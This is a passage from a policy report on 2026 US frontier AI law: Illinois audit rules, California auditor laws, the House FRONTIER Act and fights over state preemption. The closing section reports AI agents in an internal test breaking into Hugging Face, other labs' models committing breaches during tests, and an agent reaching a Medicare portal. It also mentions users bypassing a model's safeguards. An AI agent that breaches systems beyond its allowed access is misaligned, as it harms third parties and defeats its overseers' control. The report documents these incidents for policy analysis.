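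The senators feared that unpredictable restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models. They cited one Chinese laboratory's share price, which had roughly doubled after Anthropic's shutdown. The rise reflects what investors expected and does not establish that many customers switched. The concern is still sensible, because a hospital that builds its systems around one American model needs to know whether that model could suddenly become unavailable. Semafor reported that European officials and other allies had already told Washington they were frustrated at depending on its decisions.

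Some Republicans were also uneasy. At the July hearing, Representative Keith Self of Texas asked whether Congress should scrutinize the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler expected more rules on the release of frontier models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". The senators asked for written answers within 30 days and urged the administration to work with Congress on a statute.

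## State laws on independent audits, 2026

On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The law requires the largest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), no other AI law in the country requires third-party audits. In September, California enacted two laws on the qualifications and conduct of AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one.

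California had first considered compulsory audits, in SB 1047 and an early draft of SB 53. Legislators also removed audit requirements from bills on companion chatbots and on bias in health care, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The committee thought these attempts had failed mainly because nobody had settled who could audit AI, what standards they would use, and who would hold them accountable.

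Illinois had not settled those questions either, so they do not fully explain California's failures. Public support from OpenAI and Anthropic probably helped SB 315. In 2024 Anthropic had worried about the audits in SB 1047, but by June 2026 Amodei wanted the law to require outside testing of the most powerful models.

State senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed her first floor amendment to SB 315 on 11 May. The Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Democrats could have passed the bill without Republican votes, but the Republican leaders of both chambers co-sponsored it. The White House's campaign against state AI laws evidently did not persuade Illinois Republicans to oppose this one.

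### What the Illinois audit covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* largely follows the California and New York laws. It uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, and only developers above both need an audit. From 1 January 2028, these developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The audit requirement begins that day or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

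The auditor must determine whether the developer has "substantially complied" with one section of the act. That section covers:

- the safety framework, including whether the company follows it;
- the transparency reports that accompany new models;
- the summaries of risks from internal use that the company sends to the state;
- the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or the framework.

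The audit does not cover the sections on incident reports and whistleblowers. An auditor who found that a company had concealed an incident would have to report it only if the concealment also violated the framework or another rule in the audited section.

The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), described the change as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. That is fair, but a process can work as intended and still permit a dangerous release. For example, a company that promises only to "consider" a danger may pass an audit by discussing it at a meeting. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* referred to "independent inspections of AI systems", which is more than the act guarantees.

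The ban on false statements may lead the auditor to look more closely at the models themselves. If a company tells the public that its new model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, an auditor has good reason to compare that claim with the unpublished test results. The company has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

### Auditors, reports and penalties

Illinois lets the developer choose its auditor. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result.

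Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the act's requirements for auditors detailed, but no state body approves auditors. The act also does not expressly stop a firm from auditing compliance with a framework it helped the developer write, or stop an auditor from taking a job with the developer the month after an audit.

The auditor's report must describe any material deviation from the law, the reasons for it and how the developer could improve. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, such as whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

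Developers may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but must explain the redactions. State officials can request access to the report, but developers may make the same redactions for them. The attorney general might obtain the full version in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue.

Only the attorney general can seek the main civil penalties, which have the same $1 million and $3 million limits as New York's. A company can face them for skipping the audit or breaking its own framework, but an unfavourable audit report carries no automatic penalty.

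### One audit under the Illinois law

Suppose a developer has trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. In its framework, the developer promises to test whether each new or substantially modified model can help with biological weapons. It counts a modification as substantial if the extra training uses more than 1 per cent of the original computation (here, 1.2 × 10^24 operations). On 12 June 2028 the developer releases a version further trained on scientific papers, without repeating the biology test. In September it hires an auditor.

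The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the published documents. The company may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Training records show that the update used 3 × 10^24 operations, or 2.5 per cent of the original amount, so the company should have repeated the test.

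**Access to the model.** The auditor now wants to run the missing test. The act mentions materials but does not expressly mention access to a model or interviews with staff. The company could argue that access to the model is unnecessary because its records already prove the violation. The auditor could reply that nobody can judge how serious the lapse was without testing the model. The act provides no quick way to settle this. If the company refuses, the auditor can at least state the limitation in the report, which must describe the information reviewed.

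The auditor reports a material deviation from the framework and recommends that someone outside the product team decide when to repeat tests. Because the act does not define substantial compliance, one auditor might fail the company for skipping an important test, while another might pass it because it tested all its other releases.

The company receives the report on 1 December and must publish it by 31 December, more than six months after the release. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, which is 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year. The model can stay on the market in the meantime, and the company may already have replaced it.

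As under SB 53, the company could also rewrite its framework. If it raised its limit for substantial changes from 1 per cent to 5 per cent, the next auditor would apply the new limit, and a similar update in 2029 could pass without a biology test.

### California's SB 813

California's SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for private regulation. The state's attorney general would have designated private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, for renewable three-year terms. These bodies would have set safety standards and certified AI models and applications, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813*. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* explains that certification could have protected developers in lawsuits over certified models.

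The legal protection gave developers a reason to accept stricter scrutiny without the state compelling them, but it also became the main product certifiers sold. A lenient certifier could attract more clients, and an injured person might find it harder to win a lawsuit because a private body had judged poorly. The attorney general could have declined to renew a careless certifier, but perhaps only after people had been hurt.

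By January 2026, state senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, had rewritten California's SB 813. The new version would create a state commission to oversee independent verification organizations, or IVOs (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 813*, 2026). Fathom, an advocacy group, sponsored the bill. By June the bill had two levels of standards. Ordinary auditors would check whether a system met California law, and IVOs would judge whether it substantially exceeded those requirements.

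The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have enough expertise to set standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other use of AI. It preferred established standards organizations, which bring together thousands of specialists over many years. Its criticism of a small commission is reasonable, but developers would release many generations of models while those specialists deliberated.

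Newsom signed a much weaker bill on 9 September. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), omits the commission and the two levels of standards. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs, including technical expertise and independence from the companies they assess. The agency must also convene working groups to help identify standards. The law expressly does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or operate AI in California.

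Only a little of the original legal protection remains. If someone claims that an AI system caused harm, an audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could show the court a favourable report, and the injured person could answer that the auditor examined the company's procedures but never tested the behaviour that caused the harm.

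### The register of auditors

Newsom signed AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, on the same day. From 1 January 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law must first register with the Government Operations Agency. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires applicants to provide their qualifications, the standards they use and the basis for any claim that their methods are reliable, but not to pass an examination.

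The conduct rules are stricter than those in Illinois. An auditor may not evaluate a system or process that it materially helped to design or operate. It may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the client for what the audit covers. It must disclose in its report any important evidence or access it lacked. In the earlier example, the auditor would have to state that it could not test the model.

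Legislators weakened one protection before the bill passed. Earlier versions barred auditors from taking a job with a client until 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to join the developer soon afterward still has a reason to avoid upsetting it.

The agency can investigate complaints and remove auditors from the register, after giving them a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Licensed accountants can satisfy many of the rules by following their own profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. This makes compliance easier for large accounting firms, but their standards were not written for judging whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

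Neither AB 1405 nor SB 53 requires audits, so the register of auditors will initially matter for frontier developers only when a company volunteers for an audit. If California later makes audits compulsory, it will already have rules for the auditors.

### Do these laws license anyone?

None of the three laws lets a state reject a frontier developer because its model is dangerous.

| Law | Who applies or registers | What the state can do |
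|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, every year from 2027 | Fine a developer that does not file a statement or pay its fee |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that want to become IVOs | Refuse, suspend or end the designation |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who audits AI compliance with state law, from 2029 | Remove an auditor that breaks the rules |

Illinois requires large developers to file a disclosure statement much like New York's, which is a form of registration. California's designation of IVOs is closer to accreditation, because auditors can still work without it. AB 1405 comes closest to a licence, because it will make auditing without registration illegal, but it applies only to auditors.

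Bills to license developers themselves have fared worse. Clyde Vanel filed his New York licensing bill again in 2025, but the frontier law the state enacted does not require approval for models.

Other states have explored ways to approve auditors. Virginia enacted SB 384, which tells officials to study whether a system of IVOs would work, according to DLA Piper. TechNet, an industry association, cited an IVO proposal in Ohio (HB 628) and a pilot program in Connecticut (SB 5) when it warned California about incompatible state standards. Neither state required third-party audits by July, when DLA Piper described Illinois as the only state that did.

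### Paying the auditor

Illinois bans audit fees that depend on the result, but the developer still chooses its auditor for the next year. An auditor that publishes a harsh report may lose a valuable client and struggle to find another, because so few developers are above the thresholds.

Supporters can point out that companies also choose and pay the accountants who check their finances. But accountants can lose their licences for misconduct, and Illinois has no comparable regulator for AI auditors. California's register should help from 2029, though mainly with audits under California law.

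A better remedy would be to stop developers from choosing their own auditors. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that evaluators be funded by government or from a pool, so that they would not depend on any one developer. Illinois already divides the cost of administering its law among large developers. It could collect another fee the same way to pay for audits, and assign the auditors itself.

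### Finding qualified auditors

In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the market for AI auditing "virtually non-existent". They noted a lack of standard procedures, rules of conduct and resources for complex audits. Independent auditors are even harder to find for frontier models, because many people who understand the risks work for the developers or own shares in them.

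This objection is weaker against the Illinois law than against a law covering every business that uses AI. Federal officials expected the reporting rule they proposed in 2024 to affect no more than 15 companies. If the Illinois law covers a similar number, auditors will need to produce about 15 reports a year. They also have almost 18 months between the law's signing and the first audits, and the requirement gives them a reason to hire and train people. But if only two or three audit firms are ready by 2028, developers will depend on them and the state will find it hard to reject poor work.

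### What standard to apply

Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards can cover how to gather evidence or manage a conflict of interest, but they do not establish how much help with a cyberattack is too much for an AI model to give, or which test reliably measures that help.

Illinois largely avoids this problem by having auditors compare a company's conduct with its own promises. Auditors can start that work before scientists agree on a definition of a safe model. But each company still decides how much risk to accept, so a favourable report does not show that its models are safe.

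*Frontier AI Auditing*, a research paper from January 2026, argues for broader audits than Illinois requires. Independent experts would verify developers' safety and security claims and also evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. Illinois requires much of the verification but little of the evaluation, because each company decides how to incorporate outside standards into its framework.

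Waiting for complete standards would also have a drawback. Anthropic argued in 2024 that government and industry would have to learn what to test by building a trial system and studying the results. The Illinois audits could provide some of that experience if companies do not redact the methods and findings that others need to learn from.

### Access to confidential systems

An auditor needs to see information that would help competitors or endanger the public if disclosed, such as security plans and the results of weapons tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for "deep, secure access to non-public information" and notes that auditors in other industries already review sensitive material and publish conclusions that outsiders can trust.

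Illinois's security measures are reasonable, but they can weaken the audit, because an auditor who cannot copy a test record may be unable to prove later what it contained. California's AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the documents that support their results for ten years, so a firm checking the same framework for both states might struggle to comply under the restrictions Illinois permits. The developer could keep sealed copies of the evidence for the auditor to consult, but Illinois only requires it to preserve the unredacted report.

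Auditors' lack of an express right to use the model is more serious. Written records can show whether a company ran its tests, but an auditor may need to repeat the tests to learn whether the results are sound. Anthropic's June proposal would give evaluators access to a developer's most capable models and reasonable answers to their questions. It would also have them publish any disagreement with the company's main conclusions about risk. Illinois could add those rights without settling every dispute about standards, since an auditor can check a company's test result before anyone agrees on what result is safe enough.

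## The House bills and the dispute over floor preemption, June to December 2026

On 4 June 2026, two days after President Trump signed the early-access order, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft bill that would replace state rules for frontier developers with federal ones. Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the 2025 moratorium, while Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted stronger oversight of AI. LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft a true compromise and said that everyone hated it.

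### The June draft

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act resembled the California, New York and Illinois laws and used the same compute threshold. Companies above that threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework. Those with more than $50 million would have to publish a report with each new model. Developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to CAISI, or 24 hours if it put lives at immediate risk. Fines could reach $1 million a day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

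The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defined incidents more broadly than the states had. It included any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", even a harmless one. The reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, about a week after the draft's release, would probably have counted as an incident.

The audits also went further than those in Illinois. CAISI would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies of the kind that California's SB 813 later recognized, and every large developer would have to hire one. The IVO would check whether the company kept its promises, as an Illinois auditor does, and also whether its precautions were adequate, meaning that they ensured a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk.

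This definition gives auditors a permissive standard for judging safety. Suppose a model would bring its users $200 billion in benefits and has a 10 per cent chance of causing a $50 billion disaster. An auditor who multiplies the probability by the damage would easily pass the model, because the expected loss is $5 billion, far less than the benefits. The definition allows the auditor to give extra weight to deaths, or to ask whether a cheap safeguard would reduce the danger, but it requires neither.

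The draft would also have protected whistleblowers and authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, which then received $15 million.

In exchange for these duties, the draft would have suspended state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still apply general laws, hear injury suits and regulate how people use AI. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, said the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the bill did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

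The sponsors argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the risks of AI cross state lines. That is a good reason for a federal rule but a weaker reason to stop Illinois from adding its own, because an Illinois audit that exposed a dangerous model would also protect people in other states.

### The opposition

Most of the public criticism concerned preemption. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn the floor under state AI laws into a federal ceiling. His group had already begun advertising in Massachusetts to pressure Trahan. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

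Steinhauser also complained that state laws did far more for child safety. On its face, the draft would not preempt most of those laws, because they regulate how companies offer chatbots to the public. Whether his objection holds depends on how courts would distinguish development from use.

State legislators had the same worry. Broadband Breakfast reported that on 16 June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". For example, a state law forbidding chatbots to encourage self-harm would apply to a product already in use, but a company might have to retrain its model to comply, and could claim that the law really regulated development. Even if the state won, the case might take several years, and other legislatures might wait for the result before passing similar laws.

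The consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge and the labor federation AFL-CIO also criticized the preemption clause, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". One of them, Ted Lieu, had led the House's bipartisan AI task force with Obernolte.

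The software and technology associations BSA and ITI supported the draft, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that some industry groups opposed it. The White House was another obstacle because it had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

LawAI wanted Congress to reject the draft but pass a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. The sponsors' next bill partly made both changes.

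### The FRONTIER Act

The June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the sponsors divided most of it into 11 bills on topics such as research and education. They put the safety rules in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on 23 July.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
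|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Who checks compliance with the framework | A licensed IVO | Any competent outside auditor, every year |
| Who checks whether precautions are adequate | A licensed IVO, for all large developers | A licensed IVO, for "very large" developers only |
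| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None |
| State laws it would preempt | Laws specifically regulating development | "New substantive obligations" on three subjects |
| When preemption ends | After three years | No end date |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its spending test would close one gap in the state laws. A start-up with $300 million in annual revenue is exempt from the heaviest duties in California, but would face them under this bill if it had spent $1 billion on AI in three years. A laboratory that had spent billions but had no revenue would still be exempt, because the heaviest duties apply only to companies that meet both the spending test and the revenue test.

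A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Depending on their content, these requirements could prevent companies from satisfying the law with vague promises. The under secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so the bill does not address Governor Newsom's concern that small, specialized models might be dangerous.

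**Compliance audits.** The proposed federal rules for annual audits closely follow Illinois's, including the ban on fees that depend on the result. But federal auditors would have a right of access to staff and computer systems as well as documents. In the earlier Illinois example, this would give the auditor a much stronger claim to run the biology test that the company had skipped. The federal audit would cover only the safety framework, while Illinois auditors also check transparency reports, summaries of internal risks and false statements.

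**Assessments of adequacy.** Very large developers are those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. At least every six months, each would go through the following process:

1. The IVO sends its report to the company and the under secretary at the same time.
2. The company has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems.
3. The IVO has seven days to judge whether those fixes are adequate.
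4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a redacted copy and sends the under secretary its response, with the IVO's opinion.

The bill sets no specific penalty for a company whose fixes are inadequate. But if the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model under a separate section.

The under secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had warned about the problem and recommended a fix. This would give IVOs an incentive to be careful. But victims of a disaster could sue an IVO only over death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, so a careless IVO would risk only its licence.

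The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report the theft of a model's weights as an incident even if nobody was hurt. This would close a gap in the California and New York laws that would let a developer stay silent about a theft by a foreign intelligence service. But the sponsors dropped the June draft's provision on failed safeguards, so a company whose users had found a way around a model's protections would probably not have to report it until someone was harmed.

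**Enforcement.** The maximum penalty is $1 million for each day of a violation. A company that hired an auditor 90 days late could owe $90 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

State attorneys general could also sue under the federal act if they opted in to receive reports. A federal lawsuit over the same violation would pause a state's case, and a binding decision on the merits in the federal suit would end it. A lenient federal settlement could therefore prevent a state from seeking more. Still, Illinois could help enforce a federal audit duty even if Congress displaced the state's own.

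Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. Under the bill, anyone could confidentially report a safety incident, but an employee who did so would have no federal protection against dismissal. SB 53's protection for employees would probably survive, because the preemption clause does not mention whistleblowers.

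### Section 9(b) and its exceptions

Section 9(b) would forbid states to adopt or enforce any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" on three subjects: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and reports of safety incidents to governments. The bill then lists what states could still do:

- apply general laws that do not target AI developers;
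- regulate companies and people that use AI, for instance through consumer protection or civil rights law, as long as they place no substantive obligations on how developers build or release models;
- protect minors from harms such as sexual content or encouragement of self-harm;
- decide how state governments buy and use AI.

The explicit exception for children addressed one of the main complaints about the June draft. For example, if Utah's HB 286 had passed, Congress would have blocked its rules on safety plans and incident reports, but its child protection plan for chatbots would probably have survived.

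According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the sponsors wanted to match preemption to the functions the federal act takes over, but the match is poor in two respects.

First, states would lose power to regulate even where the federal act imposes no duty. The federal duties apply only to models above 10^26 operations, but the preemption clause covers anyone who builds or owns an AI model of any size. A state could not require the developer of a small biological model to report a safety incident, even though the developer would not have to report it to federal officials either. The clause also explicitly covers state rules on reporting a "material failure of a safety mitigation", which the sponsors had removed from the federal reporting duty.

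Second, the clause might leave much stricter state laws in force. New York's original RAISE bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Such a ban is not a disclosure, audit or incident-reporting rule, so a state could argue that Section 9(b) permits it. A developer would reply that the ban conflicts with the federal scheme, and might win on that ground.

On 18 November, California published recommendations for safety and security standards and for responding to AI emergencies, according to Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*. If Congress passed the July text, California might find it easier to set a safety standard than to require companies to report on their own standards.

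### Trahan's floor

On 19 November, after Democrats won control of Congress, Trahan released an outline of a rewritten bill. The new version would replace Section 9(b) with floor preemption, which would override state laws weaker than the federal act but keep more protective ones. She had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast.

The new version would also expand incident reporting, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It would require disclosures and audits when companies use AI systems to develop new models with little human involvement, a practice called recursive self-improvement.

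The July bill already required large developers to send the under secretary a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. But if a company's unreleased model designed and trained most of its successor in six weeks, the company could produce two new models between summaries. The bill did not specifically require it to disclose how much of the work people did or checked. A duty aimed at the use of AI to build new models could give officials earlier warning, provided it specified how much AI involvement counts, because programmers at every large developer already use AI for some of their work.

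Rep. Jay Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him. In July his office had promoted the bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. His office's announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, quoted another sponsor, the Democrat Scott Peters, in favour of "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards". A floor would give up much of that uniformity by letting states set stricter rules.

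A Democratic House could pass the bill without Obernolte. The Senate would be harder, because Democrats will hold 56 seats, four short of the 60 they need to end debate. Trump could also veto a bill far from the "minimally burdensome" standard he had asked for.

### Two state laws under four federal texts

Illinois will require large developers to hire outside auditors from January 2028. Suppose Utah also passes a law in March 2027 that gives developers 48 hours to tell the state about any material failure of a safeguard. Suppose the law shares a weakness with California's, in that developers must report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury. Then, in February 2028, users find a way around a released model's protections against helping with cyberattacks, but nobody is hurt.

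The table assumes that Congress had passed the House moratorium in 2025, or one of the three later texts at the end of 2026.

| Federal text | Can Illinois require its audit? | Must the developer report the bypass to Utah? | Must it report the bypass to federal officials? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 House moratorium | Not until 2035 | No | No |
| June 2026 draft | Not until 2030 | Perhaps, since the model was already released | Yes, within 15 days |
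| FRONTIER Act, Section 9(b) | Depends on the meaning of "new" | No | Probably not |
| Trahan's floor | Yes, at least where it is more protective | Probably | Depends on the final text |

Because both laws single out AI, the moratorium would have blocked them without imposing any federal duty in their place. The June draft would also have stopped the Illinois audits, as the draft's sponsors intended, but only for three years. If Congress did not renew the preemption, Illinois could start its audits two years later than planned.

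Utah would have a reasonable defence under the June draft, which preserved state authority over activities at or after a model's deployment. The bypass happened in a released model, so Utah could argue that it was regulating deployment. It would probably lose the argument if the bypass had happened in a model still in development.

**"New substantive obligations".** The FRONTIER Act does not define "new", and the fate of Illinois's audit depends on it. The word could have at least two meanings:

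- If a new obligation is one that a state adopts after the federal act, Illinois keeps its audit, because Governor Pritzker signed the law in July 2026.
- If it is one that goes beyond federal law, Illinois keeps only the part of its audit that matches the federal one. It could not require checks of transparency reports, internal risk summaries or false statements.

Developers could note that Trahan's office described the clause as "aimed at" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, all of which already existed. They could add that the bill forbids states to "enforce" laws as well as adopt them, and that the audit duty will not apply to anyone until 2028. Illinois would answer that Congress must have included "new" for a reason, and that the ban on enforcement still matters for laws that states pass later.

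Illinois has the better argument from the text, though the sponsors' stated purpose supports the developers. A judge who gives little weight to a congressional office's summary would probably side with Illinois. But if Illinois won, the act would lock in the existing patchwork of state laws. Three states would keep their laws, the other 47 could not copy them, and Illinois might be unable to strengthen its audit requirement, because an amendment would impose a new obligation. Congress could avoid the problem by deleting the word or naming a date.

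Utah's law would fail either test because the state passed it after the federal act and it goes beyond federal requirements. The bill names reporting incidents to a state as one of its three subjects, so Utah would have only a weak argument that sending a form is procedural and not "substantive". The developer would therefore not have to tell Utah about the bypass, and probably would not have to tell federal officials either.

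**"More protective".** Under Trahan's floor, developers would have to meet the federal duties whatever a state did. Which additional state duties survived could depend on how a court compared the state and federal laws. Illinois's audit covers more subjects than the July bill's, but the federal auditor has better access and the federal penalties are much higher. A court that compared the two laws as wholes could find Illinois's weaker and strike it down, while one that compared them duty by duty could let Illinois keep its additional checks.

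The outcome for Utah's law would depend on the same choice. The law's duty to report failed safeguards is stricter than anything in the July bill, but its rule on stolen model weights is weaker. Comparing the laws duty by duty would preserve the stricter duty, while federal law would still require a report of any theft. This method is better because a weak clause in a state law would not cause a useful one to be preempted.

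Broadband Breakfast asked who would decide whether a state law is more protective, but its account of Trahan's outline contained no answer. Courts could decide case by case, but that would be slow and might produce different answers in different states. The under secretary could decide faster but would work for the Commerce Department, which Trump had told to list "onerous" state AI laws. Congress could limit the under secretary's discretion with the safeguard for stricter state laws that some consumer statutes contain.

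Even then, more disclosure does not always make people safer. If a state required companies to publish unredacted test results, attackers might use them to find a model's weaknesses.

### What each side wants from a federal law

The federal duties had become less controversial. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, said in September that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and third-party audits. They disagreed about whether states could add further requirements.

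CCIA, the trade association that had estimated the savings from preemption, still wanted one national standard. It was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act in July. A federal floor would give the industry less of what it wants, because developers would have to follow the federal rules and also track every stricter state law.

A federal system could reduce that burden for incident reports by sending one report to every state that wanted it, since California and New York already plan to accept federal reports that meet equivalent standards. Conflicting audit rules, such as those of California and Illinois on keeping evidence, would be harder to combine.

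Some consumer advocates had asked for a floor a year earlier. In Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025), J.B. Branch of Public Citizen urged Congress to set strong national protections "as a regulatory floor". EPIC's director made a related argument in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025). He recalled that a federal privacy law discussed in earlier bipartisan talks would have set a national standard while leaving states their authority outside its scope. He also saw no evidence that AI companies could not comply with existing state laws.

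The July version of Section 9(b) roughly follows the privacy model, because it blocks states from regulating three subjects and leaves them most others. It would still prevent a state from responding if the federal rules on those three subjects proved too weak. That risk is greater for AI than for a slower-moving technology, and the July text has no expiry date that would force Congress to reconsider it.

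### The year-end defence bill

Lau and colleagues wrote on 1 December that the AI proposals being discussed for the 2026 annual defence bill concerned chip exports, although Republicans had tried to add preemption to the 2025 bill and the new one was an obvious place to try again. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. The Republican speaker and the Democratic leader of the House both supported adding chip restrictions.

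Neither the roundup's account of the talks nor Broadband Breakfast's 29 November articles on the fight over state laws mentioned a preemption clause. Congress had not finished the defence bill, so negotiators could still add one.

Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December on a package that combined the FRONTIER Act with the other bills. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the act after the House referred it to two committees on 23 July. Unless both houses pass it before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

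## Agent incidents and proposals for a power to stop a release, July to November 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. Agents are systems that carry out tasks without constant human supervision. These agents were part of an internal test of hacking ability and used an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

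More incidents became known over the next two months. Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google had committed breaches during tests, and in September the public learned that an AI agent had gained access to a Medicare portal.

Earlier bills dealt mainly with people who misuse a model after its release. The Hugging Face break-in began while OpenAI was still testing the model, so a power to block releases could not have prevented it. California's SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report it. With no known deaths or injuries, a report would have been required only if the agents had deceived the company in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

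### What lawmakers and companies concluded

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day.

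The bill is poorly suited to the Hugging Face case. It covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that companies offer to others. It also applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. A new model has earned nothing, so the bill might not cover it unless regulators treated it as part of an older product.

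Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, cited the same break-in when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that the bill would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for guidelines on tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. Lau and colleagues reported that more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI safety caucus in November, which plans to help investigate AI malfunctions.

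OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September. This was a change from March 2025, when it had offered the government voluntary cooperation in exchange for relief from state AI laws. Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing the risks could keep up.

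President Trump dismissed these appeals on 14 September. He called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and said existing law gave the government adequate tools. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation. But the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was already negotiating a bill that would let the government block a model.

### The proposals

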